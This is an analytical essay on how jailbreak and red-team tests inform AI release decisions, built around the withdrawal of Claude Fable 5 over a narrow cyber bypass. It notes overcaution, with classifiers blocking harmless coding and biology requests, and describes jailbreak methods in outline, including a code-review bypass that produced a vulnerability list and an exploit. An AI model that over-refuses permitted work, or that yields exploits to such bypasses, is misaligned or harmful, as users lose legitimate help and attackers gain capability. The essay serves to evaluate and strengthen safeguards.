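Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle when the two sides haven't agreed on what the safeguards are supposed to stop.

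When the model returned to service after a temporary withdrawal, Anthropic published a list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent, and proposed a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. A harmful answer on a subject outside the list doesn't count as a classifier failure, but a tester using a general list of harmful requests might count it as one. That answer could then lower a model's plain-request score without appearing in its red-team results.

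Narrower failures can remain even when no one has found a universal jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using four families of attack and 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most of the attempts, but the study concludes that the remaining weaknesses are larger than overall figures suggest. For example, a model that failed on just 1% of the goals would have failed on 78 of them.

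Three judge models rechecked every apparently successful attack in that study and decided by majority vote. This removes many false alarms but can't catch harmful answers that the original check missed, so the count of failures is probably too low.

These results are compatible with the bug bounty finding no universal jailbreak, because someone who wants one forbidden answer needs a weakness only on that goal. Fable 5 scored perfectly on FAR.AI's plain requests, so those requests couldn't have shown on which goals its defenses were weakest.

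## Which tests decide releases today?

Company executives make most release decisions, using results from several kinds of test. Anthropic and OpenAI both name red-teaming in their safety frameworks as a way to check safeguards, but neither framework sets a score that a model must reach before release. Laws in the EU and California require developers to test models or publish information, but leave the pass mark to the developer. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over what Anthropic considers a narrow bypass, although expert testers had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak.

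### Tests without a pass mark

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, and its current version took effect on 8 July. It covers, among other things, models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises safety classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built to block such help. It also promises to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. The classifier promise is the closest the policy comes to a pass mark, but the policy doesn't specify how to measure robustness, so two testers could disagree about whether a new classifier passes.

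The policy sets a higher standard for models that could do the work of the world's leading weapons specialists. Even well-funded groups should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably, and only tests with strong attackers could show whether that is true. But the policy only recommends this standard to the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following it alone, because it thinks less careful developers would set the pace of AI development if careful ones paused. The written terms of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 were stricter. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place.

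The current policy lists four kinds of dangerous capability, and none is specifically about cyberattacks. The reported bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal concerned software vulnerabilities, so the policy's thresholds would have been little help in judging how serious it was.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at either level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI has to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a threshold for success, but the framework does not specify those thresholds.

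OpenAI's examples of suitable measurements include automated and expert red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and public and private jailbreak benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't say whether scripted tests or expert attacks should count for more if their results differ. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

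OpenAI is more precise about how to measure a model's dangerous abilities. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, with thresholds set in advance. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower studies, which may include expert red-teaming. OpenAI therefore has a formal rule for moving from automated tests to slower studies of a model's abilities, but it has no such rule for testing whether the safeguards would hold.

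Simple requests may still have some influence on releases. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it runs its benchmarks of difficult conversations on the model without outer safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar". OpenAI doesn't say in the report what that bar is.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach to Anthropic's. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company tests how robust its safeguards are and writes a safety case, a structured argument that they are adequate. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release. The framework sets no maximum attack success rate.

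### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to deploy. If the case for deploying rests largely on the argument that the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment.

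Outside reviewers have less power. They can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public but can't stop a release. The company must get a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers models able to automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive can also decide without the group, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI seeks outside testing of its safeguards when it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. It may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it must judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

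In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges its own argument. The same objection applies to OpenAI. Both companies publish much of their evidence, so outsiders can dispute a decision, but often only after the model is in use.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the rules leave to judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of such a model until the company has specified the necessary safeguards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and continued smaller ones under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company would revise the framework, and Axios'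 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, while a new round of automated red-teaming was still running. It released the model two days later. Its evidence included Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on scripted cyber jailbreaks, but OpenAI didn't say what rate would have been too low.

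OpenAI introduced one binding requirement for use inside the company. Before staff can use an Astra model widely, it must pass tests of whether it stays within the limits it has been given. These tests cover what the model might do on its own initiative, not what an attacker could get from it.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to make their safeguards robust enough under pressure such as jailbreaking, and to decide by their own criteria whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could hardly meet these duties by testing only plain requests,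 though no particular result under expert attack would automatically breach them.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is also binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models when they release them. Because the law holds developers to promises they write themselves, vague promises are hard to enforce.

Companies have responded with separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices match the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also deals with Californian requirements separately from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Some of what a company's best-known safety policy contains may therefore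 not be legally enforceable.

US federal rules are less settled. The executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists early government access to new models and their safeguards as one of the company's own commitments, and proposes a voluntary testing standard for the industry. But *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news analysis, describes a "government-mandated preview" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Developers may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test if the government can restrict a model by other means, as it did ten days after the order.

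### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None had found a universal jailbreak.

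If "thousands" means at least 2,000 hours and the chance of success was the same every hour, this rules out an average search time below about 670 hours at 95% confidence. It is much weaker evidence about narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful attackers through monitoring. It also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

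At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and reported in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access ended at 9:59 pm.

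Little is public about the government's reasons, and most of it comes from Anthropic. The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It described the vulnerabilities found this way as few, minor and already known.

By 30 June Anthropic had confirmed that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, and it described a more serious result. The researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as information about how to conduct a cyberattack, while Anthropic calls it routine defensive work. Both descriptions could fit the same answer, because defenders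 and attackers both start by finding the flaw.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic named eight models it had tested on writing the exploit, and all eight could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

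This is good evidence that the answers in the report did little harm. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because an attacker could have used it on harder targets. If the bypass would produce an exploit beyond other models' abilities one time in five, a single example would fail to reveal this 80% of the time. To settle the question, testers would have to apply the technique to vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber abilities unique to its strongest models, but it hasn't published a test of this kind.

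The dispute was also about what the safeguards were supposed to block. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four categories. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. For now, they should also block high-risk "dual use" work, which helps both attackers and defenders. They should allow many low-risk requests and all benign ones.

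The list treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find the same flaw, and as low-risk if they could. By this standard, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was low-risk. It is harder to call the exploit low-risk, because the list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, with no exception for exploits that other models could write.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 reach only into this margin or slightly beyond it.

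Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. The UK AI Security Institute's results support this. By late 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious than narrow ones, in every system whose safeguards it tested.

### The fix and its cost

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the withdrawal as the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

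Before the controls ended, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known attack, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle an expert who changed the technique after being blocked. If the classifier's misses are random, repeating the same attack might sometimes work. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

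The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account doesn't include the hours of testing or the success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much expert attack the new classifier has withstood.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. So for the flaws in Amazon's report, the fix may have affected which model answers more than it affected what an attacker could learn. The fix would matter more for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

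Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Even a small increase could affect many people, because attackers are rare. If one coding request in 10,000 came from an attacker and the classifier blocked an extra 1% of harmless ones, it would block about 100 more harmless requests for every attacker's request it could stop.

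Users complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that fewer than 5% of cases went to the weaker model at launch. After the ban ended, some users found that Fable 5 wouldn't answer basic biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier to allow more harmless work.

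### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

On 30 June Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak. It was drafting them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first two measure what the attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
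| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Soon afterwards Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that turns these criteria into five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores each criterion and adds up the scores to find the level. The assessor can then raise the result, for example if the weakness has no quick fix or one answer is dangerous enough by itself, but can't lower it.

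Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated level 0 without further assessment. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the model's safeguards stay the same.

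If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would also rate 0, but the assessor would reach that rating without considering breadth. A technique tried only on easy targets could score 0 for capability gain and never be tested on harder ones, unless the assessor chose to investigate further.

The scale measures several things that a single attack success rate leaves out. A technique that works on 2% of attempts might score low for ease. One that works every time, but only on one trivial task, would score low for breadth and capability gain. But assessors can rate only techniques that somebody has already found, so the scale can't measure how many remain undiscovered.

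Anthropic has promised to start deploying fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one attackers are using to cripple a power grid. It hasn't said what severity level would lead it to delay or withdraw a model. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

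## Which test should be able to stop a release?

Failing any kind of test should be enough to stop a release, but for weapons and cyberattacks, only withstanding expert attack should be enough to clear one. A model that tells anyone who asks how to build a bomb clearly isn't ready, but an expert may need only minutes to break a model that refuses. For everyday harms such as advice on self-harm, tests with ordinary requests are much closer to sufficient. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system whose safeguards it tested, so the hardest part is deciding how much expert effort a model should withstand.

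### When the plain request is the threat

The argument for letting a test of plain requests stop a release is that it costs little to run, outsiders can repeat it, and it resembles what most users do. This argument is strongest for harms that need no attacker. For example, a person who is thinking about suicide and asks a chatbot about methods isn't trying to defeat a safeguard. In the MLCommons tests, only about 74% of answers to plain requests about suicide and self-harm passed as safe. Even allowing for false alarms, a developer could justify delaying a release on that result, without evidence from jailbreaks.

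For harms like this, the average failure rate is the right measure, because total harm depends on how often the model fails and how many people ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many independent requests a model must handle without a failure before the result tells us much.

| What zero failures would establish | Suspected rate 1% | Suspected rate 0.1% | Suspected rate 0.01% |
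|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance that a model with this failure rate would pass | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold towards a rate half as high | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A few hundred requests are therefore enough to catch a model that fails 1% of the time, but they give very little information about one that fails once in 10,000. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI agents, reports that many teams tolerate a catastrophic failure rate of at most about 0.1% in high-risk scenarios. By Kaur's figures, checking that a model meets this limit takes about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.

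The numbers are based on the assumption that every request tests something new. If a list of 520 requests consists of groups of 25 similar ones, and answers within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, the list provides about as much information as 153 independent requests. A model with a 1% failure rate would then have about a 21% chance of passing without a failure, compared with 0.5% if all 520 were independent.

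Public lists also don't closely resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. A release gate for everyday harms should therefore use requests modelled on real conversations. It should also include long conversations, because a distressed person may talk to a chatbot for hours. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, covers only single exchanges in English.

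For weapons, testing more plain requests wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who is refused and still wants the answer will try another way of asking.

### When experts decide

Those who would gate on expert attack argue that the severest harms come from determined people, so the test should involve determined people. There is also a statistical argument in their favour. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign breaks a weak model and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks a sound one. Kaur shows that when *n* independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is weak change by a factor of

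[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

If an expert attack campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of sound ones, one campaign that fails to break a model cuts the odds that the model is weak to a ninth of what they were. A test using simple harmful requests would need about 4,400 requests without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The campaign counts as one trial, however many attempts it includes.

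The same formula supports the main objection. If the experts break 90% of weak models and 85% of sound ones, a failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is weak only to two-thirds of their previous value. If they break both kinds equally often, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A red team with a high success rate may simply break weak and sound models alike. To find out, testers have to run the same campaign on a model they know to be weak and on one they believe to be sound. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models they know to be weak but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

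There may be no unbreakable model, so a rule that blocked release after any successful jailbreak would probably block every model. A workable rule would set a limit on effort, for example by allowing release only if a team of stated skill fails to find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a narrow bypass suggests that developers would also have to decide in advance how broad a jailbreak must be to count.

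Even then, two teams could reach different verdicts on the same model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results vary with who is on the red team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model, and finding no problem doesn't imply that the risk is low. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving red-teamers full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards during the test, to compensate for the much greater effort a real attacker might put in. It also recommends keeping red-teamers separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots.

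### An invented example of screening

A staged gate tests models on simple harmful requests first and sends only those that pass to expert attackers. Failing at any stage can stop a release, but only passing the expert test can clear a model for release.

Suppose experts could easily break 40 of 100 candidate models. (All the numbers here are invented.) The plain test flags half of the 40 weak models and 5% of the 60 sound ones. That is 20 weak models and 3 sound ones, so 87% of the flags are correct. But 20 of the 77 models that pass, or 26%, are also weak.

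The result depends on how common weak models are and how many of them the plain test catches.

| Weak models in 100 | Weak models flagged | Sound models flagged | Flags that are right | Passing models that are weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 5% | 87% | 26% |
| 40 | 95% | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% | 34% | 3% |
| 90 | 50% | 5% | 99% | 83% |
| 40 | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |

Few weak models will remain among those that pass the plain-request test if the test catches nearly all of them or if there were few to begin with. In the second case, most of the models it flags are sound. In the last row, the test flags weak and sound models equally often, so passing it doesn't change the probability that a model is weak. That row is closest to the situation of leading models that refuse nearly every plain request.

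Whether a 26% chance that a model is weak after passing the plain test is acceptable depends on the stakes. According to Kaur, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is weak are at most 1/*L*, where *L* is the harm from releasing a weak model divided by the harm from delaying a sound one. After a pass the odds are 20 to 57, so the plain test is enough only if *L* is below about 2.9. *L* might be that low for a mild harm that the company can correct the next day, but it is surely higher for help with a biological weapon.

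If *L* is 100, the odds must be no worse than 1 to 100. Suppose each expert campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of sound ones, as before. After one campaign, about two weak models and 51 sound ones remain, which doesn't meet that limit. After a second independent campaign, an average of 0.2 weak models and 46 sound ones remain. The odds are then about 1 to 230, so the developers can release the remaining models.

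The plain test does little for safety in this example, because two campaigns would have met the standard without it, but it reduces the number of campaigns from 158 to about 130. At 74 hours each, the time Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, this saves about 2,000 hours of expert work. The test would save more time if it caught more weak models. The 2,000-hour estimate assumes that weak models that pass the plain test are no harder for experts to break than those that fail it.

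The main objection to a staged gate is that each stage adds mistakes. Together, the plain test and the two campaigns hold back about 14 of the 60 sound models. Their developers would have to make changes or argue their case, and some would resubmit without changes. A weak model has a 1% chance of passing both campaigns, but a developer who submitted it ten times unchanged would have nearly a 10% chance of getting it through. A staged gate therefore needs a limit on retries, or a rule that earlier failures still count.

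### Letting expected harm set the bar

Since experts can break any model with enough effort, some researchers would base the release decision on how much harm would result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could do this. Specialists first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person succeeds with and how long it takes. Bans are awkward to include in this test, so a separate team measures how much time a banned attacker would lose.

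The next step is to estimate how many attackers would give up. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. Then

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. If someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r* answers, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant from the risk with it, and releases the assistant only if the difference is below a threshold.

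An invented example shows why the kind of jailbreak matters. A project needs 120 answers at two a day, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. Without an assistant, the project would take 200 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 3% | 3 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 30% | 30 |
| Each answer takes half a day of jailbreaking | 120 | 5% | 5 |
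| One universal jailbreak, found in ten days | 70 | 25% | 25 |

A model could refuse every plain request whether its safeguards remove most of the added risk or almost none of it. They remove most of it if attackers have to start again for every answer. They remove very little if one technique defeats them after ten days, and almost nothing if somebody publishes that technique.

Nobody knows *a* or *D* well, which weakens this approach. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the estimated risk could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having none. They warn that choosing very cautious values throughout may lead to repeated false alarms. The approach seems more dependable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough,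 because *a* and *D* cancel out of a comparison. In the example, a universal jailbreak produces 11 times as many extra successes as the slow method, whatever the values of *a* and *D*.

It also suits some harms better than others. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with less than $30,000 who works on a project for more than two weeks and needs many answers. A weapons project might fit this description, but a cyberattack might need only a few answers and cause damage the same day. The researchers leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

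### How the proposed rules do against the evidence

Several organisations have proposed rules that a developer could adopt now. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review before deployment of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. The rule would cover eight of the 15 models in Cisco's study. Three of those, including Nova 2 Lite, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones. Reviewing them would still be sensible, because their single-turn attack success rates were high. But the rule would not require a review of a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests.

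A limit on the worse of the two rates would avoid this problem. In Cisco's data, any limit between about 17% and 23% would have picked out the same eight models as the gap rule, so the gap rule works there only because no model did equally badly on both tests.

Conley and Chang would also hold a release for review if a new version did more than three points worse on any of the three most successful kinds of attack or the three weakest topics. They chose three points because it is above the margin of error for a whole model, which is at most 2.11 points. But if Cisco's 2,006 prompts were spread evenly over its 55 kinds of attack, each kind would have only about 36, and two more failures would be enough to trigger a review. Testers would need to repeat each prompt many times to use a rule this sensitive.

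MLCommons proposes that developers set a maximum resilience gap for each hazard before release. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this would often stop the wrong models. On average, sexual content had the smallest gap (6.41 points) but also the lowest safe rate under attack, while hate had the largest gap (25.71 points) and a safe rate under attack above the overall average. Across all 12 hazards, the rank correlation between gap size and safe rate under attack is 0.32, so hazards with larger gaps were, if anything, slightly safer under attack. A developer could even meet the limit by letting the model give more harmful answers to plain requests, which would narrow the gap. The proposal makes more sense combined with a minimum safe rate, and Goel and colleagues also recommend setting objectives for the grades themselves. They add that the benchmark isn't meant to assess risk.

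FAR.AI's Minimal Standard fits the evidence better. It requires that no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard can be used to stop a release but not to approve one, because Timm and colleagues say that failing it shows that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, but that meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model".

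Of the four main models in FAR.AI's study, this standard would have stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. A gate on plain requests could have stopped Grok, but one strict enough to stop Gemini would also have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and GPT models met the standard in two successive versions, so it is attainable. But Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that fails shortly before a planned launch probably can't fix the problem in a week.

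The standard doesn't cover attackers who adapt, although the 0.93 correlation between random and expert-designed attacks is a reason to trust it as a screen. A jailbreak that works on 70% of the requests in a domain would also fall just short of FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, but it would be nearly as useful to a criminal as a universal one.

The UK's proposal is a procedure and has no pass mark. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to take five steps:

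1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards planned for the finished product.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, with help from third parties.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

A developer could follow all five steps and still release a weak model, because the last step lets the developer make the final judgment. But the first step would have helped in the dispute over what Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop. The AI Security Institute later acknowledged that the steps set no pass mark. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the expected-harm method, which institute staff helped to develop, as one way to turn measurements into thresholds.

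### What a gate costs

If a release test counts only harmful answers, a model can pass by refusing everything. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless requests and how easily attackers can bypass them. For biology, it also recommends giving vetted researchers less restricted versions, with extra oversight. Each version would then need its own pass or fail result. Anthropic already sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, and a single result could be right for both only if the safeguards made no difference.

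Developers will also tune their models to whatever test decides a release. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test prompts secret. MLCommons has a hidden set for its safety benchmark, but the draft jailbreak benchmark draws its requests from the practice set, which developers can use in training. A company could therefore improve its score without making its model harder to attack in other ways. FAR.AI's method is less vulnerable to this because testers can draw a fresh sample of combinations for every release, though a developer could still train against the underlying techniques. Expert testing can have the same problem if a developer trains on everything the red team tries. The plan by Clymer and colleagues allows the developer to learn from red-team attempts only through the routine patching that will also run after release.

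Expert time is scarce, and companies often waste it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In the screening example, the 130 campaigns would take about 9,600 hours if each lasted 74 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Developers could reduce this by saving the longest campaigns for models whose capabilities would make a jailbreak dangerous, and running shorter ones on small models that can't help with a weapon.

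Even a good red-teaming result soon goes out of date. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A red team that searched for 200 hours would have an 82% chance of finding nothing. After release, 100 people who each searched for an hour a day would find one in about ten days on average. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue while the model is in use, with rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. Under their proposal, if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

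They chose a month only as an example. In their simulation of a slow weapons project, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still had a lot of work to do. For a cyberattack that takes a day, the developer would have to detect and block the jailbreak within hours.
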